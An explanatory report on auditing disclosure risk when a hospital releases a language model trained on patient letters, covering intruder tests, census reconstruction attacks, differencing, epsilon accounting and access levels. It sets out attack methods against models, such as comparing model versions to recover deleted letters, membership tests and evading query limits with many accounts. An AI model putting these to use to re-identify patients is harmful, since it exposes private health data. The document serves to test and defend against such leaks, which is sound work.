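| Labour Force Survey: open web and marketing data | 12 | 2 |
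| Living Costs and Food Survey: open web | 1 | 3 |
| Living Costs and Food Survey: open web and a small-area code | 14 | 5 |

The Living Costs file looked reasonably safe without its small-area code column, which anyone who knew how could work out from a postcode. More information did not always help the researcher match people to records. The marketing data contradicted what the team had found about two people, so the researcher abandoned correct matches.

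Across all four rows, high-confidence matches were right 91% of the time. In the census test, the most confident claims were right less than half the time. An intruder could therefore tell which matches to trust in the survey files, but mostly could not in the census tables. Part of the difference comes from the researcher, an expert in disclosure control who was unusually good at judging his own matches. For the last row he expected about 17 correct matches, including some shared between several records, and got 18.

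Elliot and colleagues concluded that open publication would significantly increase the risk and that the licence restrictions were needed. They had worked under limits that a malicious intruder would ignore. They did not telephone anyone, create fake accounts or visit homes.

### The 2021 census

For the 2021 census, ONS let users build their own tables online. It swapped between 7% and 10% of households and made small random changes to about 14% of the counts in a typical table, according to ONS's *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023). Counts of one were again acceptable if there was enough uncertainty about them.

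ONS ran another intruder test, which d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. ONS recruited 51 staff, and 30 of them took part in spare moments over three weeks. They made 81 claims, of which 40 (49%) were correct. Family or friends were the subject of 59 of the claims. A claim typically took 5 to 30 minutes.

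ONS's slides *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023) report that the test confirmed risks in tables with detailed categories for small areas, and that most intruders were unsuccessful. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 40 correct claims unless all 40 came from fewer than half the intruders, or ONS defined success more strictly. An audit report should give both the share of claims that were correct and the share of intruders who made at least one correct claim.

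The Government Analysis Function now suggests that an intruder test may also be appropriate when an agency links survey records with administrative ones.

### People working with language models

Intruders in the British tests searched and matched by hand. In autumn 2026 d'Entremont and colleagues ran a test in which language models did much of this work. The data came from Google searches, which an EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to anonymise and share with rival search engines. The file held groups of at most three related searches, with the day, language, region and device type.

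Six people worked on the test for three weeks. They mainly targeted named people who had attended public events such as conferences, because travellers' searches can identify them. Someone at a conference abroad who uses a language rare in that area to look up library opening hours in their small home town may be the only person who fits the search. Claude or ChatGPT built profiles of the targets from public sources. Google's Gemini, running in a locked system without internet access, looked for matching searches. At first, a person reviewed Gemini's suggestions before the team submitted them to Alphabet for checking, but later many went to Alphabet without this review.

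| | People targeted | Verified matches | Correct, of claims with a clear result | Identified, of people targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviewed each claim | 35,516 | 16 | 11.3% | 0.045% |
| No final review | 62,985 | 77 | 5.2% | 0.122% |

Without the reviewer, the test produced more identifications but less reliable claims. Removing the reviewer may not have caused either result, because the targets also changed and the team got better at writing prompts. The whole test took 283 hours, or about three hours for each verified match. An intruder without Alphabet's help would have had 1,972 names and no easy way to find the 93 verified matches among them.

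Alphabet could not give a clear verdict on 761 of the 1,972 claims, often because the person searching had not signed in. If all 761 were correct, the share of people identified would rise from 0.094% to 0.87%. The ethics board let Alphabet return only totals for batches of at least ten claims, so nobody could check whether high-confidence claims were right more often, which matters more to an intruder than average accuracy.

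### A protocol for the hospital

The hospital can borrow most of its design from these tests, but none of them has everything it needs. It should agree on the rules with an outside reviewer and write them down before anyone starts. This would leave less room for a dispute like the one over Alphabet's own earlier test on the search data. Alphabet reported identifying several people in under two hours, but the European Commission disputed how realistic and representative the test was.

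1. **Choose the targets.** Draw 200 patients at random from the 20,000, so that the results can give a rate. Add perhaps 60 whom the earlier measurements marked as most exposed, such as patients with rare diseases or letters with a one-person ambiguity set. Report the two groups separately.
2. **Get consent, or protect the answers.** Some patients will volunteer. Those with the most unusual histories may not, and leaving them out would spoil the test. For them, the hospital needs an ethics committee's approval for a design in which intruders never learn whether a particular claim was right.
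3. **Add decoys.** Mix in 100 patients whose letters the model never saw, with profiles that look like all the others.
4. **Hand out the scenario sheet.** Each intruder plays one role on it, with that role's facts, access and query budget.
5. **Run each role three ways.** People work alone, language models work alone, and people work with language models.
6. **Require a confidence for every claim.** The intruder records the name or diagnosis, the evidence and a figure from 0% to 100% before hearing any results. "Can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
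7. **Check the claims independently.** Someone who took no part in the attack compares them with the hospital's records and returns totals for each band of confidence.
8. **Destroy the findings.** Delete the claims, profiles and model logs, including any copies that a model's provider keeps. Keep the totals, the prompts without personal details and the version of every model, so that someone can repeat the test.

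In step 8, the hospital has to repair any serious leak before it deletes the evidence. One named person could hold a sealed list of the exposed patients until the repair is done. ONS locked its intruders' notebooks away and wiped the laptops after every session, which is a sensible way to handle the rest of the test material.

The colleague is the hardest role to play, because a tester doesn't know what a workmate knows. Elliot et al. proposed asking respondents to nominate a friend, neighbour or colleague, who would fill in the survey as if they were the respondent, but didn't have a chance to try it. The hospital could also ask volunteers to nominate a workmate. The workmate would write down what they know about the volunteer, and a tester would turn it into prompts. The workmate would never see the answers.

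A tester who pastes a patient's letter into a commercial chatbot discloses it to the chatbot's provider. Even a web search for the riding school and the muscle disease together could identify the woman. ONS warned its intruders that websites may store searches, and that on some sites people can pay to see who has looked them up.

To play the colleague, testers can research named people on the open web and do the matching inside a secure system, as d'Entremont et al. did. The journalist starts from a letter and searches for the patient, so the hospital should use letters from patients who have agreed to the search, or invented letters with matching invented web pages.

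### Comparing people, models and decoys

In the people-alone version, the intruder can question the hospital's model and search the web but can't use any other language model. This version shows what a persistent intruder can do without automation. The models-alone version covers far more patients, and the combined version is probably closest to how a real intruder would work. No one should attempt the same patient in more than one version, because what they learned the first time would help them the second time.

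If people alone identify 10 of 100 patients and people with models identify 22, including 8 of the same patients, the comparison depends on the 16 patients whom only one group identified. People with models identified 14 of those and people alone identified 2. If the models made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 times in 1,000, so the hospital could be fairly sure the models helped.

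Decoys show how readily intruders see false matches. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control*, this can happen when the target is not in the data, or when the data contains the target's "statistical twin", someone else with nearly the same traits. Any claim that a passage comes from a decoy's letters is false, because the model never trained on them.

Intruders can still get a decoy's diagnosis right, since general patterns may suggest it. Suppose they confidently give the right diagnosis for 20 of the 200 randomly chosen patients (10%) and 4 of the 100 decoys (4%). The patients' own letters then appear to account for 6 of the 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 12 points, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The comparison also requires decoys who resemble the chosen patients, so the hospital should draw them from the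 same clinics and years.

### What a small test can establish

People are expensive, so intruder tests are usually small and leave wide margins. If the intruders make 20 claims and 8 are correct, the observed share is 40%. The Wilson method, a standard way to find a 95% interval for a share p of n claims, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 8 correct claims out of 20, this gives an interval from 22% to 61%, so a hospital that wanted most claims to be wrong could not tell whether it had succeeded. With 80 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. In the 2021 census test, 40 of 81 claims were correct, which gives an interval from 39% to 60%, so the test doesn't establish that most such claims would be wrong.

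These intervals assume that the claims are independent, but one skilled intruder may make many of the correct ones. If 10 intruders make 6 claims each and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the 60 claims give only as much precision as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent ones.

A test in which every attempt fails also has a margin of error. If each attempt has a chance r of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So even if all 300 fail, the true rate could be near 1%, or 200 of the hospital's patients. At this 5% level, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately 3/n. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 20 patients, the hospital would need about 3,000 attempts that all fail, and only automated intruders could make that many.

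The attempts also have to be on different patients. Ten attempts on each of 30 patients make 300 attempts, but if one failure on a patient means the other nine will fail too, they count as only 30 and the limit is close to 10%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a few badly exposed patients. If 20 of the 20,000 patients are badly exposed, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing all of them. The protocol therefore deliberately adds the most exposed patients.

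### How an intruder test can mislead

A failed attack may only mean that the intruders were inexperienced or ran out of time. The 2011 intruders each had an afternoon, while Elliot and colleagues spent that long on a single target. In the test on search data, the effort per verified match fell from more than five hours to about three as the work went on. If the team had stopped early, it would have judged the attack much harder than it is. The hospital should plot successes against time and extend the test if they are still rising at the end.

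Familiar targets distort the results in a different way. The census intruders did best with their own families, so a high share of correct claims was weak evidence of the risk to strangers. An intruder who finds their own data also discloses little. Elliot and colleagues and d'Entremont and colleagues both excluded acquaintances, for good ethical reasons, but we can therefore learn little from their results about the risk from a target's colleague.

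A language model acting as the intruder may refuse to identify anyone, and a careless auditor will record the refusal as a failed attack. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 4 of the others. Its success rate is 4% of all attempts but 10% of those it did not refuse, and a real intruder could switch to a model that refuses less often. The hospital should count refusals separately and repeat those attempts with another model.

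The attacking model may also have learned the answer in its own training, as it had for some people in Wen and Li's offline tests, so an apparent success may not involve any leak from the hospital. The auditor can check by repeating the attack without any output from the hospital's model.

Ethical limits make a test weaker than a real attack, since the testers can't telephone patients as the journalist would. The hospital can allow for this when it scores the results. If the testers have narrowed a letter down to three people, the hospital should count the patient as identified, because the journalist could find out which of them it was with three phone calls.

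## Adding up disclosure across queries, tables and model versions

An intruder test covers one release, but the hospital will probably make more than one. Its model may answer thousands of prompts, and the hospital may update the model every year and publish tables drawn from the same letters. Two releases that each pass every test can still reveal a patient's diagnosis when combined.

### How totals reveal one person's figure

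In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report states that there are six engineers, and that five of them form a team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, a method statisticians call differencing.

Only people who can get the internal report can work out the salary from the published total. If that report later becomes public, anyone can work it out, even though the total has not changed.

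Grouping people or firms together does not always prevent this. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the statistics agency publishes staff numbers only for groups of them. Suppose the groups and numbers are these:

| Group | Employees |
|---|---|
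| Both businesses in North Bend | 42 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| Both bottling companies | 20 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 38 |

The first four totals are consistent with many combinations of staff counts, but adding the fifth leaves only one. Three of the totals include North Bend's brewery, and they add up to 42 + 50 + 38 = 130. That sum counts the brewery three times and each of the other businesses once. All four businesses together employ 42 + 28 = 70 people. Subtracting 70 from 130 leaves 60, which is twice the brewery's staff, so the brewery employs 30 people.

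### How agencies guard against subtraction

Within a table, secondary suppression blanks out harmless cells so that nobody can use them to recover a risky one. Across tables, agencies also try to keep their categories fixed. Suppose the hospital reports 212 epilepsy patients aged 16 to 64, and a researcher using the same records reports 213 aged 16 to 65. Subtraction shows that exactly one patient with epilepsy is 65. Using the same age bands would have prevented this disclosure. Areas with slightly different boundaries cause the same problem.

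Online table builders make fixed categories harder to maintain because users choose their own. Agencies can add small random changes to the counts, but each repeated request must get the same change. Otherwise, a user could request the same table 100 times and average out the changes. The ONS table builder for the 2021 census avoids this by giving every record a fixed random number. The random numbers of the records in a cell determine the change to its count, so the same group of people always produces the same published count.

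A user can still calculate the same total in several ways, for example by adding the figures for men and women or by adding the figures for each age group. Each sum has different errors, and averaging the sums removes some of them. Agencies therefore also need to limit which tables people can request.

### Turning the 2010 US census back into records

For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some households between areas and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. It treated tables as safer than individual records, which it released only as a 10% sample and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone could reconstruct individual records from the tables.

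The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that this person is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a complete record that no single table contains. In a larger block, every published count is an equation the records have to satisfy, and software searches for a set of records that satisfies them all. For a block of 16 people in Alabama, only one set of records satisfies every equation.

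The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks had only one solution. An attacker could confirm this from public data alone and would then know that the reconstructed records of 97 million people exactly matched those in the file behind the tables. An earlier run without two of the tables on race had established this for 83 million people, so those two tables exposed another 14 million. According to the review *Anonymization*, this is the only documented case of such an attack succeeding on real statistics that an agency had already chosen and published.

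The rebuilt records had no names, so the Bureau matched them on block, sex and age to commercial databases of named people. Each match gave a named person a race and ethnicity, which staff then checked against the confidential census answers. The commercial data produced 166.1 million matches, of which 68.5 million (41.2%) were correct. Accurate names and ages taken from the census itself produced 267.8 million matches, of which 208.5 million (77.9%) were correct.

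### How many of the matches meant anything

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared an earlier account of the attack to a clinical trial without a control group. Their simulation suggested that most of the matches would occur by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that guessing a block's majority race is not an attack, because the Bureau publishes census tables so that people can learn such things.

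Abowd and colleagues later ran the control themselves. They replaced the rebuilt race and ethnicity with a guess, either the block's most common combination or one drawn at random in proportion to its share of the block's population. They also reported separate results for the people most exposed, who differed from their block's majority, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with only one solution.

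| Share of matches that were correct | Rebuilt records | Guessing the majority | Guessing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate names and ages | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed, accurate names and ages | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the headline number. With commercial data, guessing the majority gave 76.3 million correct answers, nearly 8 million more than the attack. The Bureau's reply is convincing about the most exposed people, for whom guessing the majority mostly failed. But the Bureau had selected people who differ from the majority, so that guess was bound to fail, and the fairer comparison is 95.4% against 20.9%. The Bureau also used the confidential answers to select these people. An outsider would have to select them from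 the rebuilt records, some of which swapping had altered, and might be right less often.

The group is also much smaller than the headline suggests. The attack was correct for 560,000 of the most exposed people when it used commercial data, and for 2.3 million when it used accurate names and ages.

Muralidhar (2022) objects to the reconstruction itself. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities, so the Bureau's earlier claim of 179 million re-identifications was highly suspect. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating that, with ages grouped into bands, any two solutions could differ in at most 20.1% of records nationwide, and in none for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution. The other blocks may have many solutions,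 but these closely resemble each other.

Ruggles argued that an investigator would give up on realising that most of the reconstructed records were wrong. Most were wrong when ages had to match exactly, with 46.6% of records agreeing with the confidential answers, but 91.9% agreed when ages were grouped into bands. An investigator looking for one neighbour would rarely need her exact age, so the second figure seems more relevant to privacy.

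*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case in which anyone outside the Census Bureau used its census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is some evidence that few people try, though a successful intruder might have no reason to announce it.

The hospital's auditors need the same control whenever they combine releases, with separate figures for the patients whom general patterns describe badly.

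### Noise for 2020, and the order against it

The Census Bureau switched to adding noise under differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied this method to the 2010 data, the attack's precision for the most exposed people fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households instead reduced it only to 76.4%. The suppression rules of 1980 would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used to redraw voting districts. The researchers were Bureau staff and contractors defending the Bureau's decision, but they published the code and public data needed to repeat the reconstruction.

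American policy has since reversed. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, bans added noise in new products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarser categories the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, and cites concerns about accuracy and trust. The 2020 results stand, and the Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes that a new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

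Dwork expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The brewery example supports at least part of this, because exact totals for coarse groups can still combine to reveal one firm's figure. An agency that is not allowed to add noise has to check every new total against all the earlier ones, or publish fewer totals.

### One model and any number of answers

The hospital's model will answer any number of questions from the same parameters, so there is no fixed set of tables to check. The auditor has to assess the model together with the number of questions an intruder can ask, because one harmless answer is very weak evidence that the next thousand will be harmless.

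Several answers together can narrow down who a patient is. Suppose the model reveals three unrelated facts about one patient, each true of 1 resident in 100. The first fact fits 10,000 of the region's million people, the first two fit 100, and all three fit about one. The intruder has to know that the three facts belong to the same patient, which is easy if they come from continuations of the same letter.

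Answers can also strengthen a guess about someone the intruder has already picked out. Suppose each answer is 1.5 times as likely if the patient has epilepsy as if she doesn't. Ten independent answers would together be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely, and would raise a 10% suspicion to 86%. In practice the answers would not be independent. Asking the same question ten times mainly shows which answer the model gives most often, and once the intruder knows that, further repetition adds almost nothing. Different questions that draw on different parts of her letters could add much more.

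### Comparing versions before and after a deletion

Suppose the patient who gave up driving asks the hospital to delete her letters. The hospital retrains the model without them and releases version 2. When prompted with her age, her job and the fact that she stopped driving, version 1 names epilepsy in 60% of its answers and version 2 in 30%.

The two versions do for her what the two reports did for the sixth engineer. An intruder with version 1 alone can't tell whether it favoured epilepsy because of her letters or because of other patients'. The drop to 30% is evidence that her own letters mentioned it. Suppose a drop this large follows deletion for half of the patients who have epilepsy but only 1% of those who don't. An intruder who knows that the hospital deleted her letters, and who starts from 30%, can now put the chance at:

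(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 96%

Her request has made her diagnosis easier to infer. Comparing the two versions does not need special access. Fifty prompts to each version would usually be enough to tell 60% from 30%, and the colleague on the scenario sheet has a budget of 100 prompts. But the colleague would need to have sent the first 50 before the hospital withdrew version 1.

If only one patient's letters were deleted between versions, an intruder with access to token probabilities can look for text from them without knowing the patient's name. The intruder can generate many passages with version 1, score them with both versions and look for those that are much less probable under version 2. These are likely to come from the deleted letters. Removing 500 patients at once makes it harder to tell whose passages they are, but gives little protection to a patient the intruder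 already has in mind, because the intruder can still test her name or details in both versions.

When the hospital retrains without one patient, it also gives intruders a closely matched model that lacks that patient's data. Banaei and colleagues found that this kind of model worked much better for comparison than an earlier checkpoint.

Because retraining is expensive, developers may use unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove the influence of particular texts. An auditor should check that the adjusted model responds to the deleted letters as it does to letters it was never trained on, and separately check what the old and new versions reveal together. A very precise adjustment could pass the first check but fail the second, because if it changes the model's behaviour on the deleted letters and almost nothing else, those letters will stand out when the two versions are compared.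 Full retraining with the data in a different order changes many answers slightly, which can hide a small difference caused by the deletion.

If people have already downloaded version 1, publishing version 2 only gives them a second model to compare it with. The hospital may still have to delete her letters from its own systems and from future models, but it should not assume that publishing the corrected version protects her. If version 1 never left the hospital's own servers, withdrawing it leaves intruders with only the answers they saved.

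Adding new letters creates the same risk. If version 3 includes letters about this year's patients, passages that have become more probable since the previous version point to people who recently fell ill.

### Adding up epsilon

Differential privacy gives the hospital a way to keep count, because the epsilons of separate releases add up:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Addition works because each release can multiply the intruder's odds by at most e^ε, and multiplying these factors means adding their exponents. Ten releases with an ε of 0.5 each therefore have a total ε of at most 5. This limit holds even if the intruder combines all the releases, whatever method they use. The small allowances called δ add up in the same way, but the table omits them.

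| Releases at 0.5 each | Total epsilon | Highest belief that she is in the data, from 2% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 13% | 65% |
| 10 | 5 | 75% | 97% |

A single release looks very safe on this table, but ten releases together do not, so an epsilon that covers only the latest version is of little use to a patient whose letters were used in all ten. A patient whose letters were used in three of them has a total epsilon of 1.5.

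For many small releases, a more elaborate formula gives a lower total:

total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here k is the number of releases and δ′ is an extra allowance for failure. With 100 releases at an epsilon of 0.05 and a δ′ of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a total of about 2.7, compared with 5 from simple addition. With ten releases at 0.5, the formula gives 10.8 and simple addition still gives 5, so the hospital should use simple addition. Developers who track the full privacy curve for each release can often get a lower total than either method gives.

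If the hospital trained the model with differential privacy, a million prompts leave epsilon unchanged, because every answer depends on the letters only through parameters that the guarantee already covers. This is a large advantage over a table builder that answers each request from the original records and has to add each answer's privacy loss to the total. The advantage disappears if the hospital connects the model to an archive of letters, because the answers then draw on the records directly.

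The total epsilon covers only the data used in the protected training. It does not limit what the model can infer from forum posts that someone pastes in later, from search results, or from what the original model learned before the hospital obtained it. It also leaves out any exact table that the hospital publishes from the same letters. An annual report that counts patients with a rare disease by town has no epsilon to add, so the total stays the same even though the report may reveal more about those patients.

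### Keeping count without a guarantee

The hospital trained its first model without differential privacy, so it has no epsilon to add up. It can still set a query budget for each user and test the model up to that limit. How well the budget limits an intruder depends on how well the hospital can stop one person from using many accounts. If each account gets 100 prompts, the journalist can send 20,000 by using 200 accounts. The hospital can't limit queries to downloaded weights, so the auditor has to choose a number of queries large enough to represent a persistent intruder.

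The tests should use sequences of prompts. The auditor can repeat the inference test with 1, 10 and 100 prompts per patient, letting testers choose each question based on earlier answers. For the baseline, the auditor can allow the same number of attempts with a public chatbot. If precision is still rising at 100 prompts, a single-prompt test understates the risk.

Before releasing a new version, the hospital should also compare it with every version that outsiders have used. Suppose 50 patients have had their letters deleted. The auditor pairs each with a similar patient whose letters stayed in, and testers use both versions to guess which patient's letters were deleted. Guessing at random would get about 25 pairs right. If the testers get 40, luck is a very poor explanation, because random guessing would get at least 40 right only about once in 80,000 tries. The patients whose letters stayed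 in serve as a control group, which the first accounts of the census attack lacked.

The hospital can add up disclosure only if it knows what it has already released. A register should list every model version, with its dates, the patients whose letters it used, who had access and whether they could see token probabilities. It should also list the tables, papers and models that researchers have produced from the same letters. The hospital has to protect the register as carefully as the letters, because it shows who was a patient and who asked to be removed.

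Existing software helps with only part of this. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks tables and statistical models as researchers produce them in secure facilities, and keeps a record that staff can audit. The tool does not yet check for differencing between tables. Organisations often lack clear rules for this check, and someone would have to find the earlier outputs to compare. A register lets staff find those outputs, but they still have to decide which comparisons matter.

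The hospital can use the entry on access to decide where to start testing. If version 1 never left the secure facility and version 2 is on a public website, only researchers who used version 1 can compare the two. If both are public, anyone can, so the hospital should test that pair first.

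## Deciding on release: thresholds, access levels and review

The hospital's auditors now have match probabilities, inference scores, detection rates and the results of an intruder test. Someone still has to decide whether these risks are low enough, and for what kind of release. Agencies usually set a risk threshold in advance, choose how much access to give, and have people who did not produce the data review the result.

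### Where thresholds come from

For a file of records, the threshold is usually the highest match probability an agency will accept. A common rule for tables is to publish a count only if it covers at least five people. Applied to records, that rule would allow a match probability of up to 0.2. The 41-year-old vet's record would just pass, because four other people in the region share her age, job and town.

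The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016) is stricter. It bases the threshold on how badly a release would invade people's privacy if the data kept all its identifying details. Staff rate this from the sensitivity and detail of the data, the harm a leak could do, and whether people agreed to the release.

| Invasion of privacy | Highest acceptable match probability | Equivalent group size in the guidelines |
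|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.075 | 15 |
| High | 0.05 | 20 |

Huang and colleagues attribute a threshold of 0.09 to the same guidelines, but it is not among the three values in this table. The figure is better known from the European Medicines Agency, which recommends it for the clinical trial reports that drug companies anonymise and the agency publishes.

The vet's match probability is 0.2, so she fails the 0.09 threshold. To pass, at least 12 people would have to share her combination, since 11 would give 0.0909. Hospital letters would surely rate as a high invasion of privacy, and Ontario's limit of 0.05 would then require 20 people.

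The Commissioner's method is even stricter, because it assumes the intruder knows the target is in the file. The vet is the only match in the file, so her match probability is 1.

The Commissioner lets good security make up for risky data:

overall risk = data risk × context risk

For a public release, the data risk is the highest match probability in the file, because someone looking for publicity will pick the record that is easiest to match. For a release to named recipients, the data risk is the average match probability, as long as no record exceeds a cut-off, often 0.33. The context risk is the chance that anyone tries to identify a person in the file. The Commissioner sets it to 1 for public releases. For named recipients, staff estimate the chances of a deliberate attack, an accidental recognition and a data breach, and use the highest of the three.

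Suppose the average match probability in a file is 0.2, and the recipient has strong controls and little motive. The guidelines put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.05, which would make the overall risk 0.01. But the chance that a recipient knows someone in the file is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

Here p is the share of the population that the file is about, and m is the number of people someone typically knows, about 150. With 2% of the region in the hospital's file, the formula gives 95%. The overall risk is then 0.19, and the release fails. The formula is conservative, because knowing a patient is not the same as recognising her record, but it accounts for the fact that security can't prevent a researcher from knowing some of the patients.

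None of these thresholds is based on measured harm. The Commissioner defends the three values as consistent with earlier releases in Canada and the United States, but that consistency shows what data holders have accepted and very little about what patients would accept. The Government of Canada's *Privacy Implementation Notice 2023-01* (2023) leaves the acceptable level to be determined from context. Canada's federal privacy commissioner asks whether there is a "serious possibility" of identification, a test that sets no numerical threshold. Mondaq's *Anonymization pitfalls* describes a case in which phone location data passed because of the combination of minimum counts, contracts, access controls and supervised use.

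### Whether a model can have a threshold

Ontario replaced its guidelines in October 2025. Palisson (2026) points out in *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels* that the new version, like the old one, assumes one row per person, because k-anonymity works badly when someone appears in several places. This assumption doesn't fit a set of hospital letters, where one patient may have twenty, or a trained model, which has no rows.

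Epsilon is the obvious substitute because it applies to any release, but Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, know of no data protection authority that has set a value for it. They cite loose starting points from the US standards institute NIST, which are that 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and NIST warns that the upper end of that range does not always protect people in practice.

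A hospital that doesn't use differential privacy has to set its limit on the result of an attack. The limit should apply to the most exposed patients, not the average. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of records overall but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time, both at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The limit should also state the attack and the number of prompts, because a result of "no patient exposed" means little without them. It will go out of date as attacks improve, whereas the match probability for five people who share a combination of characteristics stays at 0.2.

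The test also has to be able to find a leak. Brännvall and colleagues work through the example of a membership test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000, run on 1,000 training records. A model that leaks nothing would produce one flag on average and three or more 8% of the time, so only four or more count as evidence of a leak. For a 95% chance of at least four flags, about seven of the 1,000 records have to leak if the test catches every leaking record, or 13 or 14 if it catches half. At the hospital, seven in 1,000 would be 140 patients, so the test could easily come back clean when several dozen patients' records leak.

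Brännvall and colleagues suggest comparing the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate, a rule borrowed from laboratory measurement. Bank regulators sort the results of risk models into three zones, because no single cut-off protects them from both rejecting good models and accepting bad ones. A bank whose result falls in the middle zone has to supply more information. The hospital could likewise decide in advance which results will lead to release, refusal or more testing.

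### The Five Safes and three levels of access

Secure facilities make the wider decision with the Five Safes, which Felix Ritchie devised at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2002–2003. The framework consists of five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the users be trusted?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
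- Safe data: how much could the data themselves disclose?
- Safe outputs: could the results that leave disclose anything?

Each question has a range of answers, and strong controls on one can make up for weak controls on another. An agency that releases an open file can't control who uses it or where, so the data themselves must be safe. In a secure facility, vetted people can work on very detailed records because staff supervise the setting and check the results. Critics object that the framework treats disclosure risk as fixed. The objection is fair for language models, because the same model becomes easier to attack every year.

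The usual levels of access for data have rough equivalents for a model.

| Level of access | Equivalent for the hospital's model | What a user can do | What the hospital can do if attacks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | Weights that anyone can download | Send unlimited prompts, inspect the parameters, train the model further | Nothing about existing copies |
| Licensed file | Monitored interface for registered users | Send a limited number of prompts and keep the answers | Tighten the limits, replace the model or withdraw it |
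| Secure facility | Use inside the facility | Run approved, logged work and take out only checked results | End access and test again |

The middle row is the weakest match, because users of a licensed file receive a copy of it, while users of a model behind an interface don't receive its weights. Sharing the weights with one partner under a contract would be a closer equivalent. The partner could promise to delete them, but Brännvall and colleagues treat such a release as irreversible, and the partner may later obtain new information that makes patients easier to identify.

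An interface gives the hospital control, though less than the table suggests. Some attacks succeed even when the service returns only a label, such as the name of a diagnosis. Users can also get around query limits by opening more accounts. Anthropic has described campaigns to copy its models in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped the campaigns if the exchanges were spread evenly.

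Auditors can use much the same membership tests whether a developer releases a model's weights or only an interface, because the best-established attacks need only the model's outputs. Releasing the weights may still be riskier. In some cases, researchers have reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its parameters, and a membership test would not show whether such reconstruction is possible.

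The interface should not have a laxer risk threshold than the weights. In Ontario's method, the threshold depends on how sensitive the data are, and access affects only the measured risk. The hospital can do the same by using one threshold for every release and measuring the risk from the intruders who could access each one.

### Review boards and output checkers

People who want to publish something are poor judges of whether it is safe to publish. The US Census Bureau therefore has a Disclosure Review Board, a standing committee that must approve data products before the Bureau releases them. In secure facilities, trained output checkers review the material each researcher asks to take out.

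Checkers use either a rules-based or a principles-based system. Under a rules-based system, every output must meet fixed limits, such as a minimum count, without exception. A principles-based system applies the limits by default but allows exceptions. According to Preen and colleagues, a researcher who wants an exception must show that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important, and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision.

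Zeros in a table show why fixed rules are hard to write. A table showing that nobody in a district earned more than a certain amount reveals something about every resident, but one showing that nobody born without a certain organ has cancer of that organ reveals nothing. A rule that treated all zeros alike would either block both tables or release both.

Principles-based checking needs more skill, and British facilities are short of skilled checkers. Preen and colleagues built their software to automate the routine part. A "pass" means only that an output has met the minimum checks. Facilities deploying it include Public Health Scotland, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink in England and the SAIL Databank in Wales.

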